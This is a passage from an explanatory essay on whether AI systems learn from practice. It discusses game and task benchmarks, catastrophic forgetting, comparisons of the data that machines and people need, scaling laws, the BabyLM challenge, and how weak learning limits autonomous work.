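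The human comparison has also improved. In July and August, Epoch AI paid 15 people, two of whom dropped out, to play under similar conditions. They could play up to ten times and earned a bonus for reaching 10 or 15 objectives. Nobody can reset a person's memory, so the researchers measured human learning as the best of the last two scored playthroughs minus the best of the first two. People may have played their early games less seriously because they knew these didn't count, although the researchers saw no sign of this in the records. Human and AI learning scores are therefore only roughly comparable.

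### Did GPT-6 Astra learn from practice?

Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about the work of one of the benchmark's developers, summarises an update of 7 October 2026, which reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Other models had played the card without using it to its full potential.

This is far above the level any model had reached in July, but it is unclear whether practice got Astra there. Astra might have tried the card in an early playthrough, found it strong and built later decks around it. It might also have picked out the card before playing, since agents can look up every card. The final scores would be the same either way. Astra's results with only two playthroughs would help show which happened, but the benchmark page gives a learning gain for Opus 5.5 and not for Astra.

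Epoch AI has banned the card so that the test doesn't depend on finding a single trick. It accepts that the trick was legitimate, and its best human participant also used it. Finding such a card through experiment would be a good example of learning from practice, so the test can no longer detect that example. But the ban makes slower learning, such as learning to manage fatigue, easier to see. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, but the human reference scores come from games that allowed it, so comparing a new model with the best human is slightly unfair to the model.

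Epoch AI's newer benchmark, SpireClimb, uses the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. According to Epoch AI, leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but by October they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This improvement was from one model to the next. A 90% win rate is a starting level and doesn't show whether a model plays its tenth game better than its first.

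### Gain over a sequence of related tasks

Practice at work usually means doing a series of different tasks that share something learnable, such as the layout of a company's database. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning. It is unrelated to Tencent's *CL-bench*, which tests learning from documents. The project page from Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists 301 task instances in six sequences: 120 hands of poker, 90 radio scans, 40 database questions, 20 medical studies, 19 software repairs and 12 sales forecasts.

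In the database sequence, an agent answers questions about product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

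Reward measures how well the agent performs. Gain is the reward of the agent with its accumulated memory minus the reward of the same agent on the same question when it starts afresh. To compare sequences, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries without memory, for a reward of 0.2, and only 3 with memory, for a reward of 0.8. If the maximum reward is 1, its normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 75%. This resembles the measure in the first section of the share of remaining errors that examples remove.

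The best of 12 systems was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record of earlier tasks in its input. Its normalised gain was 25.4%, so it improved with practice, but by much less than it could have. The same model with a notepad had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%, on a scale where zero is the performance of GPT-5.4 without memory. One needs both measures to see that practice helped this system a good deal but that it started out performing poorly.

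The results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. For the best system, learning was clearest in the sales forecasts and radio scans, while memory made little difference in poker, software repairs and medical studies. In the radio task, the agent has to report every transmitter in a band, including silent ones. A fresh copy of the agent cannot know about a transmitter that is silent in the current scan, but an agent with memory can keep a list from earlier scans. Its score therefore improves even if it gets no better at analysing a scan. In poker, the agent has to learn how an opponent plays, which takes more than keeping a list.

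### Twelve hours with one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, reports more encouraging results. It has 134 tasks in areas such as software, mathematics, optimisation and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours without a break. It can submit solutions repeatedly, and gets scores, error messages and hints in return. On one task involving gravitational waves, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 247 scored attempts.

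Single runs were irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all tasks, with three runs of each, performance closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. One such curve is

score = L / (1 + t₀/t)

where L is the level that the agent approaches and t₀ is the time it takes to get halfway there. With L = 60 and t₀ = 1 hour, the score is 30 after one hour, 45 after three and 55 after twelve. ByteDance Seed reports an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.998). An average of 402 runs will usually be smooth, however, so the fit says little about how any particular run will go.

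More attempts can raise the best score even without learning. If an agent made 247 independent attempts that averaged 43 points with a standard deviation of 5, its best would be about 57. A suitable control would take the best score from the same number of attempts by fresh copies of the agent. ByteDance Seed doesn't mention such a control in its announcement. It says large gains often came when the agent broke the problem down differently in response to feedback, which would be learning, but this is an observation about individual cases.

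The announcement also reports that the speed of learning has been doubling about every three months. ByteDance Seed gave models released between September 2025 and May 2026 two hours on each of 18 tasks and compared how much they improved. The models started at similar levels on these tasks, which is a sensible way to separate how fast a model improves from how well it starts. At the reported rate, learning speed would have risen about sixfold over those eight months.

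But this measures improvement per hour. A model that works twice as fast can make twice as many attempts in two hours, and so improve more without learning more from each attempt. Improvement per attempt would be more useful for claims about few-shot learning. The result also covers only eighteen tasks, a small part of the benchmark, and two hours of a 12-hour run.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

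GPT-5.5 improved by 24 points on EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, but its scores at Earthborne Rangers stayed flat. These results can both be correct, mainly because the agent keeps different things between attempts. In EdgeBench, it keeps its work, so attempt 51 can start from a good program written in attempt 50, even if the agent no longer remembers why the program works. Each new playthrough of Earthborne Rangers starts again on day one, and the agent carries over only the lessons it has retained.

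An EdgeBench agent can also see from its score whether its latest change helped. In Earthborne Rangers, hours of play and many random card draws separate a decision from its result, and the agent has to discover the 21 objectives itself. The agent gets 10 or 30 attempts, compared with 247 in the gravitational-wave run. Much of EdgeBench consists of programming and mathematics, which models have trained on heavily. That training may have taught them how to improve a program but little about how to improve at an unfamiliar board game.

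Continual Learning Bench falls between the other two. Each question is new, as each playthrough is, but a single fact, such as what a column name means or that prices are in cents, can help immediately. Such facts are also easier to write down than how to judge which creature to deal with first. To predict how a system will improve at a job, a tester should therefore ask whether the job is more like revising one piece of work, collecting facts about a fixed setting, or learning a skill that has to be applied to a new situation each time.

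### Keeping lessons in the input

A model can retain what it learned from earlier attempts by keeping the record of them in its input, by writing notes, or through changes to its weights. Keeping the whole record loses nothing until the input is full, but the model has to find the useful parts, and processing a long record costs money. Notes are short and can be kept after a session ends, but the model has to write them before it is clear what information later attempts will need.

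Continual Learning Bench compares the two for the same models. The table shows normalised gain with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Whole record | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |

The best system simply kept the record, but the evidence is thin for Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that doing so generally beats systems designed to manage memory. Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the whole record. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant ones, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, the same as the whole record. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, whose figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0 is ahead for that model, with 22.4% against 18.9%. The most expensive system, ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained only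 8.6%.

Asawa's team also separated two components of the gain. Stability is the gain on the first task after the environment changes, when the agent can use only older lessons. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it can learn from new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, while keeping the whole record gave more plasticity. Notes may suit a setting that changes little between sessions, while the whole record may be better when recent events matter most. A common failure was holding on to an early, mistaken belief despite feedback that contradicted it.

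The board-game results also show that a longer record isn't always better, since GPT-5.5 scored higher when the harness summarised its history sooner. More evidence that notes help comes from AgenticSTS, a system for playing Slay the Spire 2 described in The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*. Before each decision, the software assembles a short prompt for the agent from five stores, including the rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical advice. The agent never sees the full record of its play.

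The agent won three of ten games at the lowest difficulty with the memory stores off, and six with the library. If the library made no difference, a lead of at least three games would occur about 18% of the time, so the sample is too small to establish the effect. The advice also worked equally well when people had written it, so this comparison is partly another test of whether a strategy guide helps. A second comparison tests the effect of practice more directly. Agents that updated their memory between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while agents without these updates reached levels 2 to 4.

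### Changing the weights, and catastrophic forgetting

Weight updates can retain what is hard to put into words, and they take up no room in the input. With enough practice, they can produce strong performance. Gigazine's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達*, a Japanese news story, reports on Amber Eye, a program that an independent developer trained on a home computer over 13.8 million games of Slay the Spire. The developer says it wins 90% of its games at the highest difficulty.

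Amber Eye started without any skill and learned from its own games, much as AlphaZero did. At first, the developer rewarded only victories. The program always lost, so it learned that its actions made no difference to its reward. Adding rewards for getting further and for preserving health solved this. Practice then improved its play, but took far too many games to count as few-shot learning. Its first win came after about 460,000 games, and it needed 13.8 million to reach 90%. At an hour per game, a person would need more than 50 years of continuous play to get through the first 460,000.

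Amber Eye also had no other skills that further training could damage. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when further training on one task destroys a network's ability at another. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. The network quickly lost its ability to add one as it learned to add two.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Its answer to the inputs x₁ and x₂ is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An old task requires the answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 solve it. A new task requires the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Since x₂ is zero in the new task, training on it changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't find them because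 it leaves w₂ at 1.

Mixing old examples into the new training solves the problem here, because the old example pulls w₂ down. For a large language model, this means storing or regenerating examples of everything it should still be able to do, and spending compute to train on them again. A method that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 instead estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This is roughly the reverse of the unlearning step that Kravets's team applied to CLIP.

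A more recent approach confines each update to a small part of the model. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated unusually strongly. After ordinary training of all the weights on new facts, the model's score on a standard set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, and by 11% with the slot method, although the model had learned the new facts equally well. These were isolated facts, so the result doesn't show that the method could help a model retain a skill such as managing fatigue. Asawa's team tested no systems that update their weights, so the results from Continual Learning Bench don't yet show whether the slot method would outperform a long record or a notepad.

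To test for forgetting, researchers retest the system on earlier tasks. The usual measure, backward transfer, is the final score on each earlier task minus the score just after the system learned it, averaged over those tasks. If a system scored 80% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end, its backward transfer on that task is −30 points.

Backward transfer can be negative even when a model's weights haven't changed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the weights fixed while giving agents more and more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Some agents then failed tasks they had previously solved, and in the worst case, backward transfer was −34.7% after helper agents were added. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore retest it on old tasks after adding to its tools, as they would after retraining it.

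## Comparing the data needs of machines and people

The claim that deep learning needs far more data than people do usually rests on the ratio of the amount of text used to train a model to the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. Published estimates of this ratio range from about a thousand to about a million, and most of that variation comes from the choice of person, model and unit.

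### Counting a lifetime of words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives 2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 = 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that, by his estimate, go into training a leading model, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times.

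Many companies keep their training totals secret, but Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba says it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Patel also treats a word as one token. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so converting tokens to words would lower all these ratios by about a quarter.

In an earlier paper, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts the difference at four or five orders of magnitude, or 10,000 to 100,000 times. He starts from a generous figure of a million words of speech a month, or roughly 200 million by the age of 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year and may reach 400 million by that age. Children who hear little speech get about 100,000 words a month, or some 30 million by the age of 20. The table divides the sizes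 of three training sets by these figures, counting each word as one token.

| Person | Words | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | Qwen 3 (36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, heard little speech | 30 million | 17,000 times | 500,000 times | 1.2 million times |
| Aged 18, Patel's assumptions | 210 million | 2,400 times | 71,000 times | 170,000 times |
| Aged 20, heavy reader | 400 million | 1,300 times | 38,000 times | 90,000 times |

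The ratio grew 72-fold between GPT-3 and Qwen 3 because developers used more text, while people heard and read about as much as before. Models didn't become worse learners. The ratio therefore measures how much text developers chose to use, not the minimum that would have been enough. Nobody has a common level of performance for measuring that minimum, because Qwen 3 knows far more facts than any 18-year-old but still fails at things most 18-year-olds can do.

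Frank adds that researchers usually give children simple tasks and plenty of help, while they give models complicated written tasks. He argues for matched tests but expects a gap to remain, since adults can pass most of the tests given to models despite having read and heard far less than the models have.

### Evolution as earlier training

Evolution shaped people's brains before they were born, so they don't start from nothing. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results of anything like pretraining. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for the weights of a leading model. The correct figure is lower, which strengthens his argument. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters, his guess for the largest, takes up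 more than 6,000 times as much space.

So the genome can't contain a set of trained weights, but it can contain a strong prior. In the sample bound from the first section, each bit of knowledge that halves the set of possible rules saves about seven examples. One megabyte of well-chosen constraints, a small fraction of the genome, would save more than 50 million examples. The bound applies to labelled examples, not words of speech, so this figure shows only that a little knowledge can replace a lot of data.

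Frank mentions one candidate for such knowledge, an inborn grasp of objects, agents and events. Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the quantities that learning is meant to reduce. DeepMind's Agent57 offers some support for Patel's view. It had a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection, including several in which earlier agents hardly ever found a reward. The built-in reward made this learning possible, but Agent57 still needed an enormous amount of play.

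### Sight, sound and touch

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, Qwen 3's training text is 360 times as large as a person's input, down from 170,000 times when only words are counted.

The LessWrong post that disputes the gap counts bits instead of tokens and gets the opposite result. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements in guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the post counts them as 1.2 eyes. Over 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

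Patel's 100 billion tokens come to about 260 tokens per waking second, while the post's calculation gives 12 million bits per second. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. Nobody knows how much of the rest is useful for learning.

The abilities of blind people show that the volume of data can't be what matters most. Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, estimates from memory that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. By that estimate, a child blind from birth would receive only about 15% as much information as the training set contains, while a sighted child would receive about 15 times as much. Yet people who are blind, or both blind and deaf, are as capable as others except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts what people see should count the pictures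 used to train models.

The senses may still be important. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, so one sense can partly replace another. What a child learns by handling things may amount to few bits and still be hard to learn from text.

Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and the claim is doubtful for children of signing parents, who can see signing all day much as other children hear speech. Deaf children who are not exposed to a full language until late often have lasting difficulties with grammar, which suggests that early language input matters.

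### Twenty hours at the wheel

According to Patel, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Critics answer that the teenager has also had 16 years of seeing, moving and judging distances. Patel accepts this but claims that the data needs of machines and people still differ by three to four orders of magnitude.

Counting all of the roughly 93,000 waking hours in sixteen years raises the teenager's experience nearly 5,000-fold. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 25 miles an hour, that takes 8 million hours, or 86 times the teenager's total. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software switched on, which at the same speed is roughly 4,300 times the teenager's total. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless we include the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation.

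Miles driven are also a poor measure of the data a company needs. Neither company has to train on every mile, and both aim for a much higher standard than a teenager reaches in 20 hours. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles just to check that its cars do better.

The LessWrong post suggests another reason for the large amount of data. The network that steers the car has to run on the car's own computer, which limits the network's size, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

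### How much data a larger model would save

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, the brain is perhaps 15 to 20 times larger than the largest models, so people might learn from less data just because their brains are bigger.

A scaling law can test this. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

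L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers call the result the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann's team built with it.

Computing cost is proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, doubling N means halving D, and the best split is the one where a small shift in either direction no longer reduces the loss. That happens when

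α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the parameter term, A/N^α, is β/α times the data term, B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can rise by the same amount before the loss gets any worse. It can therefore become 1 + β/α times as large, and the model needs less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Constants | α | β | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
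| Corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the data for 245 of the models from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Moving the two exponents up or down by one standard error gives reductions by a factor of 6.4 to 8.0. Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore slightly high, but his conclusion holds, because even unlimited parameters would only reduce a ratio of 170,000 to about 24,000. A brain-sized model would save less. With the corrected constants, a model 20 times larger needs about a quarter of the data.

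The calculation applies only to models that split their training budget optimally between size and data. Developers often train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1's smallest version has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a model with unlimited parameters could match it with about 80 times less text using the original constants, or 170 times less using the corrected ones. Size can therefore explain much more of the gap for small models, including those in cars. But even a 170-fold reduction leaves about 90 billion tokens, over 400 times what a person hears and reads.

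### Why the formula may not apply to brains

Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person is far outside both ranges and has about two words per million synapses, while the best ratio for a model is around 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar computing budgets. Ordinary networks that are far too large for their data may therefore do even worse than the formula predicts.

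The derivation also depends on adding separate terms for parameters and data. *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact, and in most of its comparisons this gives more accurate predictions for models outside the fitted range. That weakens Patel's derivation but doesn't necessarily help his opponents. Applying the same steps to a formula with such an interaction, proposed by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, gives a reduction of only about 2.4 times. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's advice on how to split a compute budget, but that advice is for ordinary models, not ones the size of a brain.

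A more basic problem is that loss doesn't measure what people are good at. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. A formula for reaching a given loss can't show how much data people need to reason or hold a conversation, though it does show that enlarging today's kind of network won't bring its need for text anywhere near a person's. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", which may be right, but people are also learning something other than next-token prediction.

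### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers can also limit a model to roughly the amount of language a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children need fewer than 100 million words to learn a language, while large models typically use three or four orders of magnitude more. Children's exposure varies widely. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12.

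About 29 million words of the standard 100-million-word collection come from recorded conversations with children. The rest includes children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. One of the main tests, BLiMP, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". It checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

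The fourth competition's workshop is in late October 2026, so its final results are not yet available. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the public leaderboard of 8 September for the 10-million-word track, where their own entry was first. The table shows the range across ten leading entries.

| Test | Scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 67.1% to 73.1% | 50% |
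| Keeping track of objects as they move | 16.6% to 29.4% | about 20% |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 36.1% to 40.7% | 37.5% |

(The 20% assumes five possible answers per question, as in the 2025 competition.)

These models have learned a fair amount of grammar but very little about the physical world. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the multilingual track's leaderboard in May was 80.75%, for models trained on about 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the previous competition did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But they were worse than people at general language understanding, and models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at recognising when a reply is uninformative or irrelevant.

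The competition's organisers wanted to test the models with prompts alone, but models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn in context. To explain this, Charpentier and colleagues point to the work on induction heads, which appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Even with ten passes through 100 million words, a BabyLM model is trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens. Children can learn the rules of a new board game after hearing less than a tenth as many words. A different training method might produce induction heads with fewer tokens.

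### How childlike the training is

Some features of the competition favour the models. The rules now allow ten passes through the text, and before 2025 they set no limit. The organisers had argued that people also relive their experiences in memory. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that this assumption has no stated justification and that a child hears each sentence only once. They conclude that models trained on child-sized data are generally worse than people on tests of grammar.

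Teams may also choose their own text. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of stories and textbook passages written by a large language model. That model had been trained on far more than 100 million words, and the winner could benefit from this training without counting it towards its own total. The same problem affects a 2025 entry that was trained by generating stories for a Llama model to grade. Under a million words of this interaction improved some skills about as much as training on 100 million words. The result gives some support to Frank's suggestion that children learn efficiently because they take part in conversations, but the Llama model had already been trained on trillions of tokens.

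Other attempts to imitate childhood have helped less. Bazin and colleagues find that training on more child-directed speech has mixed effects, and that ordering texts by hand from simple to difficult doesn't reliably help. Adding pictures hasn't helped much either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning from the senses helps, because captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees and touches.

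### Getting more from the same text

The 2024 results also showed that teams with more computing power did better on the same data. The simplest way to use that power is to train on the data repeatedly. As mentioned in the first section, four passes through a text are almost as useful as four times as much text, but the benefit then fades. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a text, however often it is repeated, is worth at most about 16 times as much new text.

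Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang, Aonan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to write new documents for the training set. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly use connections between them, such as two documents expressing the same idea. With up to a trillion training tokens, models of 3 and 6 billion parameters trained this way beat models trained on repeats of the original text. On question answering, they achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as many original documents. If such improvements grow with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having about six times as much text (20^0.6).

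Data without any language can help too. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained a model to predict coloured grids that changed according to hidden rules, with a new rule for each sequence. After 160 million tokens of grids, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The grids helped more than preliminary training on ten times as much web text, probably because the model could predict them only by working out each rule from what came before.

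These methods reduce the data a model needs, but by far too little to close the gap with people. If the savings multiplied, a factor of 7 from unlimited parameters, 16 from repetition and 6 from synthetic documents would combine to 672, which would reduce a ratio of 170,000 to about 250. The savings probably overlap, so the remaining ratio would be larger.

### Does most of the gap dissolve?

The LessWrong post argues that evolution, childhood experience, the senses, brain size and the low cost of text each explain part of the gap. It adds that language models don't yet practise in a learned model of the world as game-playing agents do. It predicts that familiar kinds of methods will close most of the remaining gap.

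The argument is convincing against the largest ratios. Comparing a teenager's 20 hours of driving with a car company's billions of miles leaves out nearly all of the teenager's experience, and the earlier experiments on disguised video games show how slow people become without familiar cues. But the post never adds up its factors. For text, the factors that researchers have measured don't account for the whole difference. The sensory data that might account for the rest is mostly visual, and blind people learn language without it.

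Byrnes's challenge from the first section already accounts for the teenager's prior knowledge, because it allows 18 years of general experience before the 30 hours of learning to drive. The post's author replies that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the game-playing agent that plans with a learned model, might drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. He puts the probability at 60% and expects the larger version to need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer.

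Two years of continuous driving is 17,520 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so such a system would need less total experience than a person. But it would spend all of that time driving, while the teenager needs only 30 hours in the car because they also learn from years of other activities. The proposal doesn't reproduce this transfer. Byrnes grants that treating the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he rejects the idea because people keep learning throughout life and because the cortex's circuits don't resemble a transformer's layers. His challenge remains unmet until somebody builds such a system, though it shows only that a method is missing, not how different that method would have to be.

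### Learning one more skill

Patel's strongest remaining point is that even after pretraining, developers buy large amounts of expert work for each further skill. This point doesn't depend on counting a lifetime of data. His examples include specialists who turn old files into polished Word documents and lawyers who write realistic company filings. The firms that supply such work earn billions of dollars a year.

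Several experiments suggest that a pretrained model can need much less data. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a Llama model into a capable general assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 worked solutions to make a model competitive with an early OpenAI reasoning model on contest mathematics. The same year, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model through repeated attempts at a single problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

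The last result is less impressive than it looks, because all but 8.6 points of the improvement came from putting answers in the right format. The model also made many attempts at its one problem. In all three cases, pretraining had probably supplied most of the skill, and the few examples taught the model when and how to use it. Separating these contributions poses the same difficulty as separating task recognition from task learning in a prompt. The experiments show that not every improvement takes hundreds of experts, but they provide little evidence about skills that pretraining didn't cover.

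Learning to translate Kalamang from a grammar book is a better test, because a person and the models learned from the same material. Garrett Tanzer's group reported that the person scored 57.0 translating into Kalamang and 51.6 translating into English, on a measure similar to the one described earlier. The best model scored 45.8 and 44.7. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its input, came close to the person's level. So a model doesn't seem to need vastly more written material than a person does when the material explains the skill and fits into the input.

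Counting practice attempts also exaggerates the difference, because an attempt marked right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. A 500-word page holds about 2,500 bits, at one bit per letter. A student who reads a page of explanation and tries a problem twice may therefore have received more information than a model that makes a thousand attempts.

Even so, expert work is expensive, while ordinary text is cheap, so companies have a reason not to waste it. A company that could teach a model the same skill with a tenth as much expert work would save a lot of money. Companies keep buying it, which suggests they haven't found a way to do without it, at least for work that has to be reliable and that no manual fully describes. Some of the spending may also go towards covering many variants of a task, which a person would learn on the job.

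To separate these explanations, a tester could choose a skill that is absent from public text, such as writing reports that follow one company's unwritten conventions. The tester would give new employees and a pretrained model the same examples and corrections, and plot the quality of their reports against the number completed. Testing both again a week later, with the model's input cleared, would show how much each had retained.

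## Judging whether the gap limits autonomous work

An agent is autonomous here if it can complete extended work in a changing setting without people teaching it what it has failed to learn. It can still be autonomous if it waits for a manager's approval before paying a bill, but not if the manager has to explain the same supplier's habits every month. Weak learning therefore limits autonomy more when more of the job depends on lessons that nobody could have taught in advance.

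### One job, sorted by where its lessons come from

Suppose a bookkeeper at a building firm checks 200 invoices a month and decides whether to pay, query or hold each one. A tester gives three people the invoices from a past month for which the right decisions are now known. A competent outsider who sees only the invoices gets 170 right. A second outsider, who also has the firm's contracts, orders and delivery notes, gets 194 right. The firm's own bookkeeper, who has worked there for three years, gets all 200.

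| What the decision needs | Example | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| General training | The tax doesn't add up | 170 |
| Documents that fit in one session | The order gives a lower price | 24 |
| Lessons from earlier months | This supplier bills December deliveries twice | 6 |

A developer can train a model in advance for the 170, because arithmetic and tax rules are much the same at every firm. For the next 24, the model has to learn from documents in its input. The last six depend on what happened at this firm.

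Six invoices are 3% of the work, but they may decide whether the firm can run the system unattended. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of the 170 wrong, 5% of the 24 and 70% of the six. It makes about six errors a month, four of them on those six invoices. If the model flags those six, the bookkeeper can handle them and leave the rest. If it doesn't, somebody must check all 200, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. A tester should therefore record which cases the model flags as well as which it gets right.

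Some of these lessons are easy to keep, such as the double billing, which fits in a one-line note. But the system is autonomous only if it writes the note itself. It is harder to learn when a subcontractor's request for early payment is a sign of impending bankruptcy, because there may be two such cases a year and the outcome is clear only months later. Lessons also become outdated as suppliers and site managers change.

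The proportions will differ between jobs. Answering standard questions from a script may require almost no information from earlier months, while managing a building site may depend on it daily. A real analysis should also weight each decision by how much harm a mistake would do.

### The case for broad training and long sessions

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) sets out the case that the gap need not limit autonomous work, then argues against it. In this case, training on millions of tasks that a computer can check teaches models general habits, such as recovering from errors and making progress when instructions are vague, which may carry over to work that developers never anticipated. Training may be very inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

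If training costs $5 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions, training costs 50 cents per session. Spreading the cost this way works for skills that many customers need. If teaching a model the building firm's habits took $100,000 of expert work, that would come to about $42 for each of the year's 2,400 invoices, far more than paying a bookkeeper for three minutes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same distinction between common and unusual tasks, and accepts that automating the common ones is enormously valuable.

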